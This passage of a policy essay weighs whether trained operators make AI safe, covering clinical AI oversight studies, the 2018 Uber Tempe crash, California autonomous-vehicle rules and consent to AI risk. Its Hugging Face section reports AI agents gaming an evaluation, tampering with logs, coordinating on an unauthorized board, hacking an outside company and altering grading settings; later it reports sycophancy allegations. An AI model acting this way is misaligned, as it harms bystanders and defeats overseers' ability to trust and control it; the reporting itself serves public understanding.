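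The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that physicians have to be in the loop, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. His doubt is about what patients want and doesn't show whether physicians or language models make fewer mistakes.

Sumant Ranji, a physician and one of the NOHARM researchers, objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that much of the evidence comes from simulated patients and measures separate steps, such as choosing a test. Improving these steps does not guarantee better outcomes for patients. In a trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI system improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

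A model tested alone in an experiment still depends on a person, because someone has already written a tidy description of the patient. In Bean's trial, the models' success at naming a condition fell from about 95% to 66–73% when laypeople supplied the description. A hospital that removed the pharmacist from dosing decisions might lose the only person who would notice that a patient's kidney results were a year old.

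An exemption for expert users is hard to defend if the model is reliably better than the professional supervising it. Regulators would be allowing extra errors because they expect the professional to correct them, but the corrections might add more errors than they remove. In that case, the system should have to meet the safety standard without relying on a professional to fix its answers.

Dividing cases between AI and clinicians may be better than having a person check everything. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, yet its assistance did not improve their readings on average because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians read the rest,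 using AI help only when they are unsure. This would depend heavily on the AI being confident only in cases it reads correctly.

### Losing the skill to check

Professionals who start using AI may get worse at spotting problems on their own, because they get less practice. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish colonoscopy centres. It compared examinations that experienced doctors did without AI before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for finding polyps. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648.

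That is a relative fall of about a fifth. The study was observational, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain some of it. But if the cause was lack of practice, doctors who had learned the skill long before AI arrived got worse at it quickly. Trainees who use AI from the beginning may never acquire it.

Health leaders disagree about how much it matters if AI makes clinicians less skilled. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health, who wants hospitals to decide which skills clinicians need to keep. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when complications arose. Over time, surgeons became able to fix many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

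Chehade's example is reassuring about skills that nobody needs any more, but less so about a skill that the safety case relies on. If a regulator accepts a higher error rate because pharmacists catch 80% of the errors, and two years later they catch only 60%, the share they miss has doubled. A hospital would have to repeat the measurement to detect such a drop.

### What might raise the catch rate

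Training probably helps doctors get more out of AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors in Pakistan completed a trial after a course on AI. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who could not. This 28.8-point gap is far larger than the two-point gap in Goh's trial, where doctors did not take such a course. But Goh's doctors already scored 74% without AI, so they had less room to improve, and neither trial compared trained and untrained doctors using the same model. In the Pakistan trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who used it.

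Practice with quick feedback may work better than lectures. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied skilled quiz players who could use or ignore an AI teammate. Their judgment of when to trust it improved by about 10% over seven rounds, and strong players were better calibrated than weak ones. Quiz players soon find out whether an answer was right, but a pharmacist may never learn that a dose was slightly wrong. A hospital would therefore have to provide the feedback, perhaps by planting errors in a training version of the AI tool and showing pharmacists which ones they missed.

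Changing how people and AI work together has produced some of the clearest gains. Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused Goh's cases and scoring in a trial with 70 clinicians, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). The clinician and a customized GPT-4 each assessed the case, then the AI listed their points of agreement and disagreement and critiqued both assessments. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. Neither result differed significantly from the AI's score alone. But scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after clinicians consulted the AI as a second opinion.

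A second opinion also has to be independent. In a sample of the cases where the AI saw the clinician's three diagnoses first, its supposedly independent list included all three 48% of the time. When the AI went first, this happened only 3% of the time. A hospital could avoid the problem by having the AI answer before it sees the clinician's view, and showing the clinician that answer only after they have committed to their own.

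Explanations are a less reliable remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not fully prevent the loss of accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), changing how the AI presented its advice changed how often people followed it, but did not help them tell good advice from bad. With one design, people rejected 43.8% of wrong advice and followed 67.8% of right advice, while with another they rejected 35.4% and followed 77.4%.

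Citations can even make errors harder to catch. When CORA was wrong and a doctor's first answer was right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with misleading citations may have been harder. Still, they suggest that letting doctors review the basis for a recommendation, as the FDA's exemption requires, may not be enough for them to catch errors. Chanda and colleagues found that citations also helped doctors accept right answers, so removing them would take away that benefit.

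Professionals also need enough time to check the AI's output. The review of medical education found that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and the FDA already excludes time-critical tools from its exemption. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) observed 20 professionals working with AI. Experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied and skimmed. But the ways of working that preserved people's understanding tended to leave more of the task unfinished. If a hospital buys an AI tool so that each pharmacist can process more prescriptions, its pharmacists may have too little time to check the output well.

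*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers some encouraging evidence from a trial in clinics, where a chatbot called PreA helped prepare patients' consultations. The researchers found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had its help and the notes of doctors who did not, which suggests that the doctors were not just copying it. But the comparison cannot show whether they noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

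A second AI system may be the most practical aid. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) again gave AI-trained doctors six cases with AI recommendations, three of which contained errors. This time the recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the 72 doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors without these cues.

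The researchers had planted the errors, which may have made them easier for other models to spot than a mistake that all the models tend to make. If the traffic light also works on errors the models make on their own, it could help people with no medical training, since a patient at home can see a red light as well as a pharmacist can. But the pharmacist is much better placed to work out the right dose afterwards, while the patient may have to stop and call someone.

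## Does a trained operator protect bystanders?

A pedestrian may not know that a car is driving itself and cannot question its software, whereas a patient can point out that a dose looks different from last month's. If the software makes a mistake, the pedestrian depends on the operator noticing in time or on a safeguard that works without the operator.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph while a trained safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, supervised it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

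| Seconds before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would stay in the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
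| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, too late to steer around, and a one-second delay on braking began |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded, and the software planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

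Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. The car gave the driver no warning during the delay. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not just make it less severe. Uber relied on the driver to handle such emergencies.

Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its standard system with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and a driver who did nothing. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

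The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course and found that a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Herzberg might therefore have been safer in front of an ordinary Volvo with an inattentive owner than a test car with a trained driver.

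### What the safety driver was doing

Vasquez had most of the qualifications an expert-user exemption might require. She had completed three weeks of training, which covered the software's limits and how to watch for jaywalkers. She had driven the same route 73 times with the software in control, and Uber had rewarded her performance a few months before the crash. The NTSB found that her licence, experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash.

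But she was often not watching the road. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it.

The NTSB concluded that the operator was looking at her own phone, on which her account was streaming a television show. According to Fox News, her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging app for Uber employees while the show played on a phone on the passenger seat. If they were right, part of the distraction came from her job.

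The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her less hard. A trained operator could therefore have protected her, but Uber had made that less likely. Until the autumn of 2017, each car had one person to watch the road and another to record what the software did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars.

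Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 drivers breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of drivers as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB does not decide legal liability. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Scripps News reported.

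When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and monitored drivers' attention in real time. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and changed the software to expect jaywalkers. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and prevented the crash. The technical changes would protect a pedestrian even if neither person in the car was watching the road.

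### How California treats drivers, owners and empty cars

In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers test cars, and *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers cars for sale or public service. Both use a scale of automation from the engineering body SAE International. At level 2 and below, a person must supervise constantly. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions but may prompt a person to take over. At levels 4 and 5, the car doesn't need a person to take over.

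| In the driver's seat | What the rules ask of that person | What the rules ask of the manufacturer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test driver | A good driving record, company training, readiness to take over at once | A permit, a safety case and $5 million to cover claims |
| Owner of a level 3 car | Agreement that they understand its limits, readiness to take over | A permit, test miles, a safety case and a way to stop if the owner does not respond |
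| Owner of a car with ordinary driver assistance | Nothing beyond ordinary driving law | Nothing, because these rules begin at level 3 |
| Nobody | Not applicable, though remote staff need training | A permit, supervised and driverless test miles, and a safety case |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. California requires manufacturers to describe one even for a test car with a trained driver, so the driver's training does not replace evidence about the car.

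Test drivers must have held a licence for three years with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured anyone. They must also have no conviction for drunk or drugged driving in the past ten years. These rules might have excluded Vasquez, who had received two speeding citations in the two years before Uber hired her. But Uber could not have told from a clean record whether she would stay alert on her seventieth trip around the same loop.

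Owners of ordinary driver-assistance systems face the fewest new requirements, although their cars rely most on the driver's constant attention. Other vehicle-safety laws still apply to these cars, but their manufacturers do not need the test miles or safety case that the DMV requires for level 3 automation and above. A pedestrian's safety may therefore depend on an untrained owner supervising software that has met a lower standard of evidence than the software in a driverless taxi.

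Before first using a level 3 car's automation, an owner must accept an agreement stating that they are fully aware of its capabilities and restrictions. The manufacturer must also explain how it will educate people who buy the car second-hand. The agreement helps the owner decide whether to take a risk, but it does nothing for a pedestrian, who has not agreed to anything. The pedestrian gets more protection from the requirement that the car be able to stop safely if the owner does not take over.

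California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the stages a manufacturer must complete before it can apply to run a commercial service with driverless vehicles. A manufacturer of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one. For heavy vehicles, each stage is 500,000 miles. Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official request. Police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

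The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety. If a car completes 50,000 miles without injuring anyone, its true rate could still be as high as one injury crash every 17,000 miles, at 95% confidence. Uber's fleet had driven roughly 560,000 miles on the 11.2-mile Tempe route before the crash, in about 50,000 trips. The safety case therefore has to provide most of the evidence. The law blog Inside Global Tech notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", so the DMV has no numerical threshold for judging the safety case.

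### Waymo's record without drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has far more evidence than California requires. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

For someone crossing the road, a low crash rate matters more than a trained person in the driver's seat. In an invented example, a test car makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its safety driver catches 95% of them, which leaves one uncaught error every 200,000 miles. A driverless car that makes such an error every million miles is five times safer, even with nobody to catch it.

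Waymo's analysis compares the cars with human drivers in general, so it does not show whether safety drivers would help. The same cars under trained supervision might have done better still. Waymo also did the analysis itself. The figure covers all injury crashes, including those that hurt only people inside a car, so the reduction for pedestrians and cyclists could be larger or smaller.

An average can also hide a weakness on one kind of road. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month, according to the car news site Carscoops, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which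 did not yet have a fix.

A safety driver would probably have recognized a row of police cars as a reason to stop. Human drivers may not all misread the same closure, but cars with the same software can all make the same mistake. California's response reflected this risk. It restricted the whole fleet on freeways but still allowed the cars on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week.

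### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows that a system can harm outsiders even when only its developer's own specialists are using it. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit security flaws, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to the public broadcaster KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

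*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes the findings of an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Within four hours, agents found a way to cheat on the test. They then spent several days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

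According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. METR thought the agents did so mainly to learn how the test was scored. Either way, Hugging Face was a bystander, because it was not running the test.

OpenAI's experts missed the break-in, which Hugging Face detected and stopped days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. They may have missed it partly because there were so many agents. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language summary from Argentina's defence university, UNDEF, reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the seven days METR examined. At a minute each, reading them would take about 1,170 hours, so keeping up would have required about 21 people working eight hours a day. Those people would first have had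 to know that the message board existed.

Agents also harmed the operator six days after that period ended. According to OpenAI's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, five agents ran commands on the company's research computers on July 19, changed the evaluation's settings and obtained private grading code.

OpenAI allowed three investigators to work on its premises for a total of six days, according to METR's opening statement, reproduced by beSpacific (2026). METR also wrote that, apart from exceptions it noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted the law to require access like the NTSB's for serious incidents. METR itself has called for independent investigations of the most serious cases. The NTSB could publish a second-by-second account of the Tempe crash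 because Uber provided detailed records, but it did not need Uber's permission to investigate because Congress had given it that right.

### Lawsuits, internal use and liability to third parties

State officials reacted quickly. A coalition of attorneys general argued that OpenAI's failure to make its products safe posed an imminent risk of substantial harm to their states, according to the Iowa Attorney General. Alabama's Attorney General announced a subpoena on August 24 (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California had opened its own investigation by early September, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a Shopifreaks newsletter summarizing a Politico report.

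California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state's central allegation is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The court has not decided whether this is true. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, which supports the state's case because the company could have expected some of them to attack the wrong target. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents and that METR had documented dozens more at major AI companies. But the state may have to show that OpenAI should have foreseen an attack of this kind and scale.

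California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models that a developer uses only internally. As enacted in 2025, it requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of these assessments and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

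SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in at another company can do real harm and still fall far below that threshold. SB 53 also doesn't require anything like the permit and $5 million in insurance that a car company needs before it tests a self-driving car on a public road, even with a trained driver. Yet an agent with internet access can reach far more strangers than a test car can.

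The SAFE AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would give bystanders a clearer legal claim by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the publication Transformer. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The draft had one Republican backer in early December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The draft SAFE AI Act is nearly the reverse of the RISE Act, which would protect developers from some lawsuits when a licensed professional uses their product. Under the SAFE AI Act, a company in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation from the developer even if the people running the test were highly qualified. It is less clear whether the act would help a cyclist hit by a sedated patient, because a court might not treat a wrong dose as a model's action against the cyclist.

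### The accidents that operators prevent

Crashes and lawsuits are a biased sample because they mostly come from cases where an operator missed something. The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash also contains evidence that Uber's drivers protected other people.

In one earlier incident, an oncoming vehicle entered a test car's lane. The operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. The swerve may have prevented a head-on collision, but Uber recorded the event as one of 37 crashes and incidents. It might not have recorded the event if the parking space had been empty.

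Operators also told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the software was driving. The software was poor at predicting where they would go, yet the NTSB's summary of the 37 incidents mentions no other pedestrian being hit. The software may have handled some of these encounters, and some pedestrians may have stepped back, but operators probably prevented some collisions.

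About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. When the software made its mistake about Herzberg, it gave no alarm until 0.2 seconds before impact. Training may therefore work much better for failures the system warns about than for those the operator has to discover.

Hugging Face's trained staff stopped an attack by another company's agents, which may have protected Hugging Face's users. But the staff worked for the potential victim, not for the company running the agents.

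Crash records can make safety drivers look less effective than they are, or more. Suppose safety drivers prevent 49 collisions and miss one. They have caught 98% of the dangerous errors, but the crash records show only the failure. If a driver fails to notice a cyclist and the cyclist swerves out of the way, there is no crash, so nobody records the driver's failure.

California's earlier rules, listed in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, required companies to report disengagements, the times when a car left autonomous mode. These reports were the closest thing to a public count of how often drivers prevented harm, but a cautious driver may take over when there is no danger. The 2026 rules put more emphasis on system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, so the figures may not include a driver who gently steers around a pedestrian.

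Uber asked its drivers to mark whether each takeover was critical, but the buttons stayed on the screen for only ten seconds. It would be better to replay every takeover in a simulator, as Uber and Volvo did after the crash, and estimate what the car would have done without the driver's intervention. If the replays show that drivers are still preventing several injuries every million miles, the car is not ready to run without them, even if it has never crashed.

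## Can patients and the public give informed consent to AI risk?

A pedestrian in front of a test car cannot consent to the risk, but a patient or a chatbot user sometimes can. Their agreement counts as informed consent only under certain conditions, which medicine took a long time to accept. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) note in *Can AI be Consentful?* that the Hippocratic tradition advised doctors to conceal most things from patients. The Nuremberg Code, a response to wartime medical atrocities, helped change this. Since the 1970s, bioethicists have asked whether a patient has capacity, adequate information and a free choice. The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of US research ethics, treats understanding as a separate condition, which makes four: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and capacity. Disclosure covers benefits and alternatives as well as risks, and a choice is voluntary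 only if the person can refuse and nobody is manipulating them.

US rules for research on people prohibit consent forms from asking participants to give up their right to sue for negligence. This protection matters for AI because it means people can agree to a risk without giving up compensation.

### Patients whose doctors use AI

In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2020) imagines a patient with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends surgery instead of monitoring the tumour. The doctor explains the operation and its risks, including incontinence, but does not mention that an AI system recommended surgery after analysing the patient's records.

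Cohen, a Harvard law professor, concluded that US courts would generally not hold a doctor liable for failing to tell a patient about the use of AI. He thought they might, though it was uncertain, if the patient had asked about AI, if the system was especially opaque or had an unusually large role in the decision, or if the hospital used it to cut costs rather than improve care.

Consent law mostly concerns the risks of a treatment. Doctors do not normally tell patients which textbook or lecture led to a recommendation. A patient who sues usually also has to show that fuller information would have changed their decision, which is hard if the treatment was a reasonable choice anyway.

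Courts have sometimes wanted patients to know more about who is treating them. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a patient use her surgeon's inexperience with a difficult brain operation as evidence that she had not given informed consent. A hospital whose software has a poor record with certain kinds of patients seems to be in a similar position to that surgeon.

*Race in the Machine*, a law review article, also argues, on grounds of justice, that doctors should tell people of colour when they use medical AI, because the technology probably reproduces the unequal care that earlier patients received. This is a stronger case for disclosure than a general right to know about software, since it identifies a risk that differs between patients. It also suggests that telling patients "we use AI" is not enough. A patient with failing kidneys would learn much more if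 told that the dosing assistant performs worse for people with their condition.

Legislators have gone further than the courts. The table lists some state rules, based on the Texas Legislature's text of Senate Bill 1188, FindLaw's *Texas Business and Commerce Code*, Dark Daily's *Certain States Develop Their Own AI Regulations for Clinical Communications*, and Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan's *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026).

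| State | When the rule applies | What the patient must receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas, since September 2025 | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis | Disclosure |
| Texas, since January 2026 | A provider uses AI in relation to care or treatment | Notice by the first day of service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency |
| California, since January 2025 | Generative AI writes a message about clinical information | A notice on the message |
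| Maine, enacted April 2026 | A mental health professional uses AI to listen or record | A request for consent |
| Arizona, from January 2027 | A behavioural health service involves AI | A request for informed consent, which the professional must document |

Neither Texas law requires the patient's agreement. The 2026 notice must be clear, in plain language and free of "dark patterns" (designs that steer people into choices they did not intend). But a provider may deliver it through a hyperlink, which many patients will never open. Pierce (2025) reports in *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* that Texas largely lets physicians choose how to disclose AI use, though penalties under the 2025 law range from $5,000 to $250,000.

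California does not require its AI notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. This exemption makes sense if the review removes most of the risk. But in a dermatology study, doctors ended up with the right answer in only a third of the cases where their AI was wrong, which suggests that review may not remove most of the risk.

Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) found that many of the year's bills on mental health care required affirmative consent, sometimes on a separate form, instead of notice alone. Affirmative consent gives patients a chance to refuse, but whether their choice is voluntary depends on what happens if they do. If a hospital runs every prescription through the same software, a patient who objects may have to find another hospital.

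Patients have reasons to want to know when AI is used in their care. In a 2025 survey of about 2,000 US adults, Paige Nong and Jodyn Platt found that roughly two thirds had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. In another 2025 study, Joanna Cavalier and colleagues at Duke University found that patients slightly preferred AI-drafted replies to medical messages, but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI was the author. A patient's satisfaction with a message is not evidence that they consented to how the hospital produced it, so this drop in satisfaction is a weak reason for hospitals not to disclose AI use. Neither study tested whether patients understood how the AI could fail.

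Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, suggest building on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together. The prostate patient's doctor could say that the software recommended surgery, explain why they agree with it, and ask how much the patient minds the risk of incontinence. This would take more of the doctor's time than providing a hyperlink.

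Disclosure also cannot make a bad tool acceptable. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that bioethicists should separate respect for patients' autonomy from the duties to benefit them and treat them justly. A hospital that knows its assistant overdoses kidney patients should stop using it for those patients, even if they have signed consent forms.

### Chatbot users and terms of service

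Someone who uses a chatbot at home has usually accepted its terms of service, but that is weak evidence that they read the terms, let alone understood them. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 university students signed up for an invented social network. Its terms would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Of the students, 98% missed clauses that let the network share their data with employers and the National Security Agency and required them to hand over their first-born child as payment.

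Terms of use may be frank about risk. OpenAI's terms from December 2024 warned that output might be inaccurate and that users should not treat it as a substitute for professional advice. They also capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid over the previous year. Consumer law may override such a cap, but a medical researcher could not put a similar limit in a consent form.

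Even a careful reader of the terms would have trouble knowing what they had agreed to. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that a patient normally consents to a specific procedure with known risks, carried out by identifiable people over a limited time. But a chatbot user may sign up for recipes, then ask about chest pain a year later and get an answer from a model that did not exist when they clicked "accept".

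Developers cannot fill this gap completely because they do not know all the ways a model will fail. Pistilli and Trevelin make a similar point about data, noting that a voice actor who lets a company train a model for audiobooks cannot foresee everything the model might later generate in that voice. Cohen quotes the law professor W. Nicholson Price, who distinguishes developers who will not explain how an algorithm works from developers who cannot. A disclosure law can compel an explanation only from the first group.

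People can still consent when some risks are unknown. Volunteers for the first human test of a drug accept unknown risks, and space companies must tell their passengers that unknown hazards exist. A chatbot developer could publish the failures it has found, say how often they occur, and admit that there will be others. It could also tell existing users when it discovers a serious new failure, as researchers are expected to do when a finding might change a participant's mind about taking part.

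People would still struggle to understand the risk, because few would work out from the terms of service how a small risk per answer adds up over repeated use. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one health answer in 1,000 is dangerous. Someone who asks three questions a week for a year would have about a 14% chance of receiving at least one dangerous answer (1 − 0.999<sup>156</sup>).

A user's capacity to consent can also change. They may be calm when they open the account and in the middle of a psychotic episode when they next ask for advice. A surgeon would notice if a patient no longer seemed to understand the operation, but a consent box ticked months earlier provides no such check.

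### The states' suits against OpenAI

The attorneys general of eight US states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. They claim the company misled people about the risks of ChatGPT, so the suits directly concern disclosure. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The main allegation by states suing OpenAI is that it made unfounded safety claims about a harmful product, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage violence and suicide. The states also say OpenAI should have known of the dangers because whistleblowers had raised them. Nagle (2026), in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT’s Safety*, reports that the company is accused of concealing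 risks to public safety. If that is true, even a user who had read all the terms would not have given informed consent, because OpenAI's other statements would have contradicted the warnings.

The states also object that the models imitate human emotion and tend to flatter and agree with users (sycophancy). They allege that OpenAI used these traits to manipulate people and make them dependent. This claim is about voluntariness and will probably be harder to prove than the one about disclosure, since people also return to products because they like them.

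OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company as saying that no system can be perfect and that it will keep adding to safeguards such as parental controls and reminders to take a break. OpenAI also wants states to make policy for the whole industry instead of one company. That is a fair point about regulation, but it doesn't address whether OpenAI told its users the truth.

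Florida had already sued in June, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a Texas suit against both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Well before this, a bipartisan coalition of officials had written to AI companies asking them to do more for users who may not realize the dangers, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025).

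### Children and teenagers

The law generally presumes that minors lack the capacity to accept serious risks. In US medical research, a parent gives permission and the child, if old enough, must also agree. If a study offers the child no direct benefit, a parent can usually permit only slightly more than minimal risk, although an adult could volunteer for much more. A teenager's click to accept an AI product's terms is therefore very weak evidence of informed consent, and a parent's click should not permit every risk an adult might take.

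Parents also need accurate information, which helps explain why the states' suits emphasize what OpenAI told parents. Parents cannot supervise a risk that their child hides from them, and Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and at times discouraged them from sharing it with parents, authorities or friends, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

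Fortune notes that all the alleged incidents may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide and sexual chats. In October, the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some of these protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until the company had a safe product for teenagers.

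The suits separately allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* reports that Florida's suit seeks an order to stop the company from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Permission to store a child's messages is separate from permission to give the child medical advice, and a parent might reasonably grant only one.

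A developer can treat minors differently only if it can tell which users are minors. Manatt Health counted more than 37 chatbot bills in early 2026 that would make users create accounts and submit age information. Adults would lose some privacy under these checks. Silverboard and colleagues report that Oregon will require extra safeguards for minors from January 2027 and will let harmed users sue. A right to sue is useful here because it doesn't depend on the child having understood the risks beforehand.

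### Professionals as users

A doctor or lawyer is better able than most people to understand an AI system's answer, but may know little about how the system produces it. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer with about 30 years' experience filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He told the judge he had not known that ChatGPT could make up cases. He had asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it had said yes. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

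He knew how to look up a case and how serious a false citation was, but he didn't know that language models can make up cases. If he had known, he would have checked. This is now widely known, but each new model may fail in ways its users have not seen before. Similarly, Cohen's doctor could be an excellent surgeon and not know which patients were missing from the software's training data.

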